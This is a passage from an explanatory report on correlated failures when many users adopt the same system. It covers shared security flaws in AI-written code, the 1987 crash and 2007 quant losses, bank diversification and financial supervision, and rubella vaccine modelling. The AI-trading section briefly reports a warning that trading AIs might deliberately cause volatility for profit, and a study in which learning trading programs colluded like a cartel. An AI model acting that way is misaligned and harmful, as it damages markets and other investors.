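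To see whether the wording of a request mattered, they asked for the same application in five different ways. On average, about a quarter of an application's weaknesses appeared in more than one of the five versions. The rest appeared only once, so chance still accounts for many of the weaknesses.

Weaknesses also carried over between types of application. On average across the models, 54% of the weaknesses in one type also appeared in at least one of the other four, while 36% appeared more than once within the same type. Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that models apply the same coding habits whatever the task. The carry-over supports this, but the gap between 54% and 36% is weaker evidence, because the 54% comes from searching four types instead of one. A weakness with a 20% chance of appearing in any one type has a 59% chance of appearing in at least one of four.

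Human programmers have habits too, and the experiment did not include any for comparison, but one programmer's habits reach far fewer programs.

### Flaws that different models share

The more flaws AI models share, the less companies can limit the damage by using different models. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same three office tasks: collecting product data from a website, sending a batch of emails and sorting files. They found 17 classes of weakness. Nine appeared in code from all three models, and 14 appeared in code from at least two.

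This evidence is thin because there were only nine scripts and each model wrote each script once. Another AI tool, Claude Code, reviewed the scripts, and nobody checked its findings by hand. The researchers told it to list no more than five problems per script, and it listed exactly five every time. That limit may have hidden other differences between the models, and a reviewer that tends to report the same problems could also make different scripts look alike. Copilot has largely run on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so it may not be an independent third source.

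The evidence is better for libraries, the ready-made code that most programs rely on. Older versions of a library often have publicly known security flaws. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each library. The models chose at least one version with a known flaw in 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model. The study covered only libraries with some recorded flaw, so the share would probably be lower for libraries in general.

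The models often chose the same versions. The requests library, which fetches web pages, has more than 50 versions, but 75% of the version labels the models gave it were 2.31.0. Ten combinations of library and version made up 26% of all the vulnerable choices. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the known flaws were public before its training data ended. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models tend to choose older versions because these appear more often in their training data. If so, models from competing companies can share a flaw because they learned from similar text.

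The study's method probably exaggerates some of this agreement. When a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release. The most common vulnerable choice was version 6.0.1 of Django, a tool for building websites. That version came out after most of the models' training data ended, so most of those entries probably came from the researchers' rule. The rule cannot explain the preference for version 2.31.0 of the requests library, which was already old.

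### What people release

Programmers can edit or reject what a model writes, so finished software may be more varied than raw output. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs that people published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, so they cover the years before and after AI assistants became common.

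Many of these programs set a *random seed*, a number that fixes the program's random choices so that others can reproduce the result. Almost any number works, but programmers already favored 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of seeded submissions used the number 42, and that share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. It then rose by about 1.2 points a month, reaching 91.9% in May 2026.

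To test whether the rest of the code had also converged, Burtch compared submissions to the same contest in two ways. One measure counted the words and word pairs that submissions shared. The other used an AI model trained to match programs by what they do. On 25 test programs, this second measure grouped programs that used the same method, even when their variable names differed.

After ChatGPT's release, the text of contest submissions became more similar, including variable names, libraries and routine steps such as loading data. There was no detectable convergence in how submissions solved the problem, including their choice of machine-learning algorithm. However, contests with more signs of AI use did have slightly more similar approaches, although this association was about half as strong as the one for text.

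Burtch attributes the pattern to what people ask for. A contestant tells the model which method to try but seldom mentions the seed or how to load the data, so the model supplies its usual choice. If this is right, shared flaws are most likely in details that people leave unspecified, such as a library's version, how long a program waits for a reply or how much an error message reveals. The seed 42 is harmless, but its spread shows that an arbitrary default can reach nine in ten programs within four years.

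*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of 1,000 leading projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives some evidence that AI-written code repeats the same flaws across projects. Nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects. Some of this repetition may have other causes, because the researchers had to infer which code AI had written, and programmers copied insecure examples from one another long before AI. AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine code that connects other parts, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings.

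Some evidence from GitHub is less worrying. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), 87.9% of the AI-written code had no identifiable weakness of a recognised type. Some weaknesses appeared across tools, while others were common with one tool and absent with another. But about 92% of the sample came from ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about how much the tools' weaknesses overlap.

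Kaggle may also be a poor guide to ordinary software. Contestants have to beat everyone else to win, so they have a reason to try something different, and they can quickly see from the scoreboard whether it worked. A programmer fixing a bug at an insurance company usually doesn't care whether a thousand other companies fixed it the same way. That programmer may let the model choose the whole approach, and approaches could then converge too.

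The contests provide slight evidence that similar programs can share a hidden weakness. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and decides the final ranking on another part, which it keeps hidden. Across 129 contests, severe collective drops between the two scores were about twice as common where the published programs were most alike. The typical contest with similar programs did no worse than the typical contest with varied ones. Correlated failure would produce this pattern. But most of the variation in similarity came from differences between the contests' tasks, so the result is not evidence that AI caused the drops.

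### How much agreement is too much?

Studies of language models answering questions have larger samples than the studies of code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

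If the same is true of code, better models will fail less often, but a larger share of their remaining failures will coincide. Several of the models in the coding studies already have more capable successors, so the flaw rates in those studies may be out of date, while the overlap between models may persist or grow.

Some of this agreement may arise because some inputs are harder than others, rather than because the models are alike. Suppose two programs with no connection to each other run on the same 1,000 inputs. Each fails 1% of the time on 900 easy inputs and half the time on 100 hard ones, so its overall failure rate is 5.9%. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give an estimate of 1,000 × 0.059², or about 3.5, inputs on which both fail. But both will fail on about 25, nearly all of them hard.

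Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two sources of test results with a baseline that accounted for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. Question difficulty may explain part of this correlation too, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong.

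Adjusting for question difficulty can hide a real monoculture. Researchers have to estimate how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, so questions that every model fails because of a shared weakness will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. A correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right.

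The choice of baseline affects what to do about joint failures, but not how many there are. If an input makes every program fail, all the users are harmed at once, whether the input was difficult or the models had learned the same mistake. If the input was difficult for everyone, code from another model or a human programmer would probably fail too, and a clearer specification or better tests would help more. If the models had learned the same mistake, a model trained differently or a human programmer might avoid it.

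### Asking several models

Engineers have long tried to protect critical systems with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program, and all the versions run and take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson were testing this idea. Paying several teams is expensive, but AI can write extra versions cheaply.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. A version counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. They measured the benefit of voting as

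(*V* − *S*) / (*I* − *S*),

where *S* is the average reliability of a single version, *V* the reliability after voting, and *I* what voting would achieve if the versions failed independently. The result was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five. When one model wrote all the versions, it fell below 0.3.

With five versions, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have given about 0.95. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. Even programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. The calculation of *I* treats all tests as equally hard, so differences in difficulty probably explain part of the shortfall.

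*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. It used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screen of 200 tests. Of a million further inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the specification.

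| | Failures of a single version | Failures after voting | Failures after voting, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, five versions | 12% of problems | 9% | About 5% |
| Missile-defence program, three versions | 387 per million inputs | 131 | Fewer than 1 |

The average of 131 is misleading because 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions had no failures. The others must have failed on an average of about 416 inputs, slightly more than the average single version. These totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions sharing a fault that appeared on the same 419 inputs, and one other pair sharing ten failures. A group of three would then fail on those 419 inputs whenever it included at least two of the 18.

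If that explanation is right, adding versions does little to outvote the fault. A version chosen at random has the fault 38% of the time, and most versions have it in 31% of groups of three and 27% of groups of five. If more than half of all versions had the fault, larger groups would do worse than smaller ones.

Using several models can be a poor safeguard when the majority decides automatically, but comparing their versions during testing can be a good way to find flaws before release. If a group contains even one version without the fault, the versions will disagree on those 419 inputs, and an engineer can investigate. All three versions have the fault in only 5% of groups of three, and all five have it in only 0.5% of groups of five.

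Comparing versions of a program works best when there is one correct output, as with a payroll calculation. Two shopping sites can differ in many harmless ways, and an engineer could not investigate every difference. Comparing versions also requires a test input that triggers the fault. The 48 versions had all passed the first 200 tests, which is unsurprising when a version fails on only about 400 inputs in a million.

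Using several models also doesn't help if all their programs use the same faulty library. Choosing the most accurate model from each company may provide less variety than it seems to, if code follows the pattern that Kim and colleagues found.

### Fixing one flaw everywhere

When insecure programs share a flaw, they are easier to find once somebody has discovered it. Suppose 10,000 programs are insecure. If they all contain the same faulty passage, one discovery is enough to write a scanner rule that finds them all, whereas if they contain 100 different flaws, each affecting 100 programs, investigators have to make 100 discoveries. The similarity in wording that Burtch measured makes such searches easier, even though it is a poor measure of danger.

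A model's developer can also look for its recurring mistakes. Kordonsky and colleagues propose extra tests and automatic rewriting whenever a model produces sensitive features such as logins or payments. Wang and colleagues found that telling the models to choose safe library versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source substantially reduced the number of known flaws. A single company could apply such limits to every program it builds.

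Some shared flaws are much harder to repair. For 95% of the vulnerable library versions in the study, every release in the same major series had at least one known flaw, and moving to a different series can require changes to the program itself. Searching for a specific passage of code will also miss programs where the same mistake is coded differently, although a test input that triggers the mistake may still reveal it.

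Correcting the model protects only the code it writes afterwards. The owners of existing programs still have to learn that they are affected, and many will not know which model wrote which parts of their code. Public vulnerability databases help with reported flaws, but a scanner can search a company's private code only if the company runs the scanner.

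## Financial markets: failures caused by shared strategies

Investors can share a trading rule just as companies can share code. Testing the rule on one investor may reveal no fault, because the danger comes from many investors following it at once. Financial markets provide some of the best evidence on harms that depend on wide adoption, partly because exchanges record the time and price of every trade. This section covers two cases, the crash of October 1987 and the losses of quantitative funds in August 2007. People designed the trading rules in both cases, although computers did much of the calculating.

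### How selling causes more selling

Suppose a pension fund tries to limit its losses by selling 2% of its stocks for every 1% that prices fall. This works well for one small fund, because other investors buy the stocks at close to the last price and the fund has less to lose from the next fall.

If many funds have the same rule, a fall in prices makes them all sell together. Their sales push prices down again, so they have to sell more. Let *s* be the share of all stocks that these funds own, *a* the percentage of their stocks they sell for each 1% fall, and *k* the percentage by which prices drop when investors sell 1% of all stocks. An initial fall of 1% then leads to a second fall of *g* = *a* × *s* × *k* percent, a third of *g*² percent, and so on. If *g* is below 1, an initial fall of *d* grows to

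*d* / (1 − *g*).

The table takes *a* = 2, an initial fall of 5%, and an invented value of 10 for *k*.

| Share of all stocks under the rule | *g* | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 5.01% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 8.3% |
| 4% | 0.8 | 25% |
| 5% | 1 | Continues until the funds have sold everything or other buyers step in |

A trial with one fund would match the first row and show no problem. Doubling the share from 2% to 4% triples the total fall, so experience at 2% would also be a poor guide to the effects of wider adoption.

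### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

In the 1980s the Los Angeles firm Leland O'Brien Rubinstein and its competitors sold large investors a rule of this kind, called *portfolio insurance*. Computer models calculated how much a client should hold in stocks and in cash at each level of the market. Most portfolio insurers adjusted the mix by trading *futures*, contracts whose value follows a stock index, because this was cheaper than trading the stocks. When their sales made futures cheap, other traders bought the futures and sold the stocks, which pushed down prices on the New York Stock Exchange too.

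Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) reported that insured assets had grown in two years from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion, or 2% of the value of all US stocks. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash under the banker Nicholas Brady, put the total at $60 billion to $90 billion. It also found that pension funds with this protection typically put more money into stocks because they expected that they could sell quickly.

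The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after bad trade figures and a proposal to tax corporate takeovers more heavily. By Friday evening the market was down about 10%. A typical insurance model called for selling more than 20% of a client's stocks after a fall of that size, so the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion of the $60 billion they covered, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

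On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. That day, according to the task force, insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of stocks, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of stocks directly. These sales were a small fraction of what their models required. The insurers had relied on what the task force called an "illusion of liquidity". The market could absorb any one client's sales, but it could not absorb all the clients' sales on the same day.

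A week before the 1987 crash, the Wall Street Journal reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (cited in Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

Investigators disagreed about how much the insurers contributed. Their $4 billion of futures sales made up over 40% of futures trading excluding exchange members' trades for themselves, but about 21% of all futures trading. Their stock and futures sales together made up about 15% of all trading in stocks and futures that day.

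Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, compared the timing of trades and price changes. Their *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) rejects the "cascade theory", in which insurers' futures sales and the linked stock sales drive each other. The insurers' heaviest selling did not coincide with the weakest futures prices. On 26 October the Dow fell another 157 points with no reported trading of the kind that links the two markets, and it closed only 55 points above its level on the day of the crash. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what stocks were worth.

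Other official bodies took positions in between. Carlson reports that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where much of the futures trading took place, thought that portfolio insurance had contributed significantly but that it could not explain the size of the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that other investors could not tell how much insurance selling was still to come, which may have discouraged them from buying.

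Events on Tuesday 20 October 1987 resembled an unrandomised switchback experiment. The Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15, which cut most portfolio insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When trading resumed just after one o'clock, the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This fits the feedback explanation, but the Dow may also have risen because the suspension removed the very low futures prices that had been frightening buyers.

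The CFTC's timing test would miss sales by traders who acted before the insurers did. But the lack of a recovery is good evidence that forced selling did not cause most of the fall. The economist Richard Roll also found that markets fell around the world that October, many by more than the American one, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American product. The insurers probably made a large fall faster and deeper.

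### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Some hedge funds use computer models to choose hundreds of stocks to buy and hundreds to *short*, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If the two sides are equal, a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on the fund. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable of these funds suddenly lost money. The press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% since the start of the month.

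The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, looked for signs of shared positions in public stock prices. They simulated buying the previous day's losers and shorting its winners each day, across more than 3,600 US stocks. This strategy normally makes a small profit because part of each day's price movement tends to reverse. But if a large fund sells for days on end, the losers keep falling and the strategy loses money. Its losses can therefore reveal a forced sale without any information about who is selling.

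| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | Same strategy with borrowed money | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The strategy's daily returns typically varied by about half a percentage point in 2006, so the three-day loss was far outside the usual range. The third column is for a hypothetical fund that held $4 of stocks and shorted another $4 for each dollar of its own money. Such a fund would have lost over a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening. If it had kept all its positions, it would have been down less than 2% for the week, but many funds had already cut theirs to stop the losses.

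Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. This lowered the prices of stocks that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had shorted, which forced these funds to sell too. The quick recovery supports this explanation, because prices would probably have stayed down if the companies had become less valuable. In 1987, by contrast, most of the fall in prices lasted.

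The funds could end up with similar positions without copying one another because their models learned from the same historical prices, and many funds used the same commercial software to control risk. Similarly, AI models that learn from similar text may choose the same insecure library versions.

There had been warning signs of crowding. Khandani and Lo show that the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, while more money flowed into funds of this type. A fund with $2 of combined positions per dollar of capital in 1998 needed almost $9 by 2007 to earn the same return. But falling returns can have other causes, such as calmer markets, and they don't show when a forced sale will happen.

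The two researchers called their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. In a follow-up with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used data on individual transactions, which pointed to a brief sell-off on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, a day before the large losses in the table. From 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew money from the market. Simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing stocks suggested that funds had begun selling in July and continued until the end of the year. Outsiders could reconstruct the episode in detail only after it had happened.

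### When every bank diversifies in the same way

A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail, because a loss on one of them matters less. But careful banks can end up spreading their money in the same way, and *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) shows that this makes them more likely to fail together.

The simplest case has two banks and two assets whose losses are independent. Suppose that each year an asset has an 8% chance of losing 15% of its value and a 2% chance of losing half. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its money. (These numbers are invented.)

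If the first bank buys only one asset and the second buys only the other, a loss of either size ruins the bank that holds the asset. Each bank has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

Now let both banks split their money equally between the assets. A 15% loss on one asset costs each bank only 7.5%, so both survive. They fail if at least one asset loses half its value, or if both lose 15%. The chance of this is

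(1 − 0.98²) + 0.08² = 4.6%.

| | Each bank buys a different asset | Both banks split their money equally |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Splitting its money equally between these assets gives each bank its lowest possible risk, 4.6%, so both have good reason to do it. With these numbers, specialised banks are better for society only if two failures together do more than five times as much damage as one. That could happen if customers of a failed bank can normally turn to the other.

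A regulator that checks one bank at a time would approve of the change, because each bank has become safer. The conflict disappears if there are enough assets. With four independent assets, each bank could split its money between a different pair. Each would still have a 4.6% chance of failing, but the chance of both failing would be only 0.2%. Beale and colleagues therefore want regulators to encourage banks to diversify in different ways. Companies that protect themselves by using several AI models likewise gain less collectively if they all choose the same ones.

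### What financial supervisors measure

Drug and software regulators mostly assess one product or company at a time. Financial supervisors also assess individual institutions, but they try to measure how similar those institutions are and what would happen if they all acted at once.

One approach is to add up different funds' holdings of the same asset and compare the total with how much the market can absorb. Suppose a stock trades $100 million a day, and total sales of up to 10% of that don't move the price much. A fund that owns $50 million of the stock needs five days to sell it. If 20 funds each own that much, they need 100 days to sell it all, but a fund that considers only its own holdings will still calculate five days.

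In 1987 this sum would have been fairly easy. According to *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, 16 firms accounted for almost all the portfolio hedging and linked stock-and-futures trading for customers. But no single agency was responsible for watching stocks and futures together, and the task force recommended appointing one. Outsiders had less information in 2007. Large US investment managers had to publish their stock holdings every quarter, but they could do so up to 45 days after the quarter ended and leave out their short positions. Since the 2008 financial crisis, larger hedge funds have had to send US regulators confidential reports about their borrowing and holdings.

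Supervisors also look at whether banks depend on the same suppliers. A simple measure is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which is the chance that two banks picked at random have the same supplier. If three suppliers have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market, that chance is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, or 46%. If the two largest suppliers run on the same AI model, the chance that two banks depend on the same model is 82%. Supervisors can miss this shared dependence if they record only whom each bank pays. Britain has created a regime for overseeing technology companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, but in July 2026 the Bank of England was still stressing the need to put it into operation (*Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

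A *system-wide stress test* combines institutions' reactions to the same shock. Ten funds may each have a sound-looking plan to raise £1 billion by selling bonds, but the plans cannot all work if the likely buyers would take only £4 billion in total. The Bank of England completed its first such test in 2024, with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It asked each firm how it would respond to a hypothetical market shock, combined the answers, and then asked again about the worse conditions those responses would create. The test showed that some funds were counting on loans that banks would not have made. The Bank is now exploring changes to the market for loans secured by government bonds, and a second test covers private lending and investment.

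These methods have missed important dangers. In September 2022 the prices of British government bonds fell sharply, and funds that managed pension money with borrowed cash had to sell bonds, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. It later said prices had moved far more than the funds' own risk checks or regulators' stress tests were likely to have covered. Even a test of the whole system can miss a danger if the people who design it choose too mild a shock.

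After 1987, US exchanges also introduced *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when the market falls by a set amount. Like an automatic software rollback, they can work before anyone knows the cause. But they would not have helped the quantitative funds on 7 and 8 August 2007, because the overall market rose on both days.

Supervisors now observe some crowding before a crisis. The Bank of England reports that a small number of hedge funds follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets, using a lot of borrowed money. After war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, those markets became volatile, and hedge funds amplified price movements in British government bonds as they reduced their borrowing. The market kept functioning, partly because pension-related funds had become more resilient since 2022.

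### Will AI traders act alike?

Regulators fear that AI could make such episodes more common. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) examined the risks of AI in the financial system. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank warned that firms with similar models and data could take similar positions and worsen a sell-off. The Bank also thought AI might reduce herding by improving risk management and tailoring investments to individual clients. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* also describes the concern that trading programs might learn that volatility is profitable and deliberately cause it.

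These were predictions, and officials have reported little direct evidence for them. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). This is only mildly reassuring, because in the same month the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, described authorities' monitoring of AI as being at an "early stage", with significant gaps in their knowledge (The Star, *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up*, 2025). *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by April 2026 British regulators were warning that firms had begun to use AI in trading and in assessing credit risk, but it gives no supporting figures.

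In 2024, the International Monetary Fund found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed stock funds took more than a year. Some AI-run funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020. This is weak evidence of herding, because funds can all trade more without selling the same assets.

The Financial Stability Board has finalised 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. But an institution can manage its own AI carefully and still hold the same positions as everyone else.

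Official warnings about "AI risk" in finance often concern risks other than shared strategies, such as debt and cyberattacks. The Bank of England discusses the rapid growth of borrowing to build AI infrastructure such as data centres. If AI companies earn less than expected, their lenders could lose money, and a wider variety of trading models would not protect them. The Bank's main concern about the most advanced AI models is that attackers could use them to find and exploit software flaws. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the FSB's chair also warned about such models, alongside growing leverage, in an August 2026 letter to the G20 countries. These risks could combine with shared strategies. For example, bad news about AI companies could start a sell-off that similar trading rules then amplify.

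Experiments with AI traders give mixed results. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of people. Each trader received a private hint about what an asset was worth, saw what earlier traders had done, and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models mostly relied on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had. But instructions to maximise profit could make them herd when following others was the most profitable choice.

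The experiment is good evidence about imitation, but imitation was not the main problem in 1987 or 2007. The traders in the experiment were given separate hints, whereas copies of one model reading the same news may all reach the same conclusion without looking at each other's trades.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied simple programs that learned to trade by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, as if they had formed a cartel. In some conditions, this happened because the programs shared a learning bias that made them stop trading aggressively after a few bad results. The shared design led to shared behaviour, but the market was artificial and the programs were far simpler than current AI systems.

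In a letter that Parliament published in April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank was running scenarios and simulations of AI risks, with a focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The website Claw Times quotes the letter as saying that the work will also consider how AI agents' objectives should take account of public policy. A firm might, for instance, instruct its agent to sell more slowly when the market is falling fast. That would help other investors but could cost the firm money, so few firms are likely to adopt such a limit unless regulators require it of their competitors too.

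## Simulations of wide adoption before it happens

In the Bank of England's stress test, real firms said how they would react to an imaginary shock. A simulation replaces the firms, or people, with equations or small computer programs. Researchers can then set adoption to 100% before anyone has been exposed to the real product. Experiments can rarely reach full adoption, and the French coaching trial, for example, fell far short of it.

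A simulation contains only the mechanisms its builders thought of. A simulation of a painkiller for cattle, for example, would have included vultures only if its builders already suspected that the drug could harm the birds.

### Two kinds of model

A *compartment model* divides a population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and immune people. Each day, *β* × *S* × *I* / *N* people move from the susceptible group to the infected one. *S* and *I* are the sizes of those groups, *N* is the whole population, and *β* is the number of people one case would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. A fraction *γ* of the infected recover each day and become immune. The model takes these rates, the groups' starting sizes and the share of people who get a vaccine, and calculates the number of cases over time. Dividing *β* by *γ* gives *R*₀, the number of people one case infects when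 nobody is immune.

An *agent-based model* tracks every simulated person separately. At each step, the program calculates whom each person meets, randomly determines whether an infection passes between them, and updates everyone's age and health. Researchers set the rules for individuals and observe how the whole population behaves as a result. Because the results vary by chance, they run the program many times. Frey (2024), in *Congenital Rubella Syndrome Does Not Increase with Introduction of Rubella-Containing Vaccine*, averaged 10,000 runs for each scenario, starting with a million simulated people.

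Compartment models run faster and are easier to check, but agent-based models better show how an infection can die out in one place and return years later. Agent-based models can also simulate traders or taxpayers.

### Rubella: a warning that came true

Rubella is usually mild, but infection early in pregnancy can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or *congenital rubella syndrome*, a group of birth defects that includes deafness, cataracts and heart problems. Without a vaccine, most girls catch rubella and become immune long before they can become pregnant. Vaccinating some babies makes the virus rarer, so unvaccinated children tend to catch it later. Fewer people catch rubella overall, but more of those who do may be pregnant.

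A simple compartment model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that without a vaccine people catch rubella at an average age of eight, that everyone lives to 70, and that people of all ages mix equally. If a share *v* of babies get a perfect vaccine at birth, the yearly infection rate among 25-year-olds is

(1 − *v*) × *λ* × *e*^(−25*λ*),

where *λ* is the yearly infection rate among people who are still susceptible. Vaccinating half of all babies cuts *λ* from 1/8 to about 1/16. It also leaves many more adults susceptible.

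| Babies vaccinated | All infections (no vaccine = 100) | 25-year-olds still susceptible | Yearly infections per 1,000 25-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 4% | 5.5 |
| 30% | 70 | 8% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 49 | 11% | 6.6 |
| 70% | 27 | 13% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 14 | 13% | 2.3 |

Vaccinating 30% of babies prevents 30% of infections but raises the infection rate among 25-year-olds by a quarter. That rate falls below its original level only when more than about 62% of babies are vaccinated. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated women would show only the benefit, because all the extra infections are among the unvaccinated.

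Epidemiologists worked out this danger in the early 1980s. In *Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction*, Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter give the minimum safe coverage for the United Kingdom as 55%.

Greece stayed below that level for more than a decade. *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) describes how doctors began giving one-year-olds the vaccine around 1975, at first mostly in private practice. Greece had no policy to reach most children or protect young women. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. The share of pregnant women in Athens who were susceptible to rubella rose from 11% in 1980 to 36% in 1990–91.

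A large rubella epidemic followed in 1993. Patients' average age was 17, compared with about eight and a half in the early 1960s. Doctors reported fewer cases than in the 1983 epidemic, but more people aged 15 and over fell ill. Investigators then confirmed congenital rubella syndrome in 25 babies, or about 25 per 100,000 births, and at least seven of them died. This was probably the largest outbreak of the syndrome in Greece since 1950.

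Greece had no routine system for counting affected babies, and the search after 1993 was probably more thorough than earlier ones. But Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think doctors were unlikely to have missed an earlier outbreak of the same size. Falling birth rates can also raise the age of infection, because fewer new children are available to infect, so vaccination may not explain the whole shift. Lambach, Silal and colleagues (2024) say only that the effect "may have been observed" in Greece and Costa Rica, in *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*.

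### The cost of a cautious assumption

The same theory later delayed a useful vaccine. In 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries to introduce rubella vaccination only if they could reach 80% coverage. According to VIMC (2024), a consortium of vaccine modellers, that threshold was based on an *R*₀ above 8. More recent estimates for countries without the vaccine are much lower.

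In Frey's simulations, the long-run effect of vaccinating 60% of babies depends on *R*₀. If *R*₀ is 3, vaccination halves the number of affected pregnancies, from about four per 1,000 births to two. If *R*₀ is 7, it doubles the number, from one to two. If *R*₀ is 5, the average stays at about 2.2, but the number varies more from year to year. The middle 95% of years range from 0.3 to 4.7 without the vaccine and from 0 to 8.2 with it, because the virus disappears for a while and then returns to a population with many susceptible adults.

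In 2024 two modelling groups simulated 18 vaccination scenarios for each of the 19 countries that had not introduced rubella vaccine. Congenital rubella fell over 30 years in every scenario that included the vaccine. That September, WHO's advisers dropped the 80% condition but still recommended a campaign to vaccinate older children when a country introduces the vaccine.

Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues report in *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* that 15 countries, home to about 21 million infants, still lacked rubella vaccine in 2024. Many are poor or at war, so the threshold was not the only obstacle. But the threshold probably left some babies with birth defects that even an imperfect vaccination programme would have prevented.

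### Pneumococcus: the right mechanism, the wrong size

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections, although most people who carry it in their nose and throat stay healthy. It has more than 90 types, and in September 2006 Britain began vaccinating children against seven of them. Carrying one type can make it harder for another to settle, so removing seven types may let the others spread.

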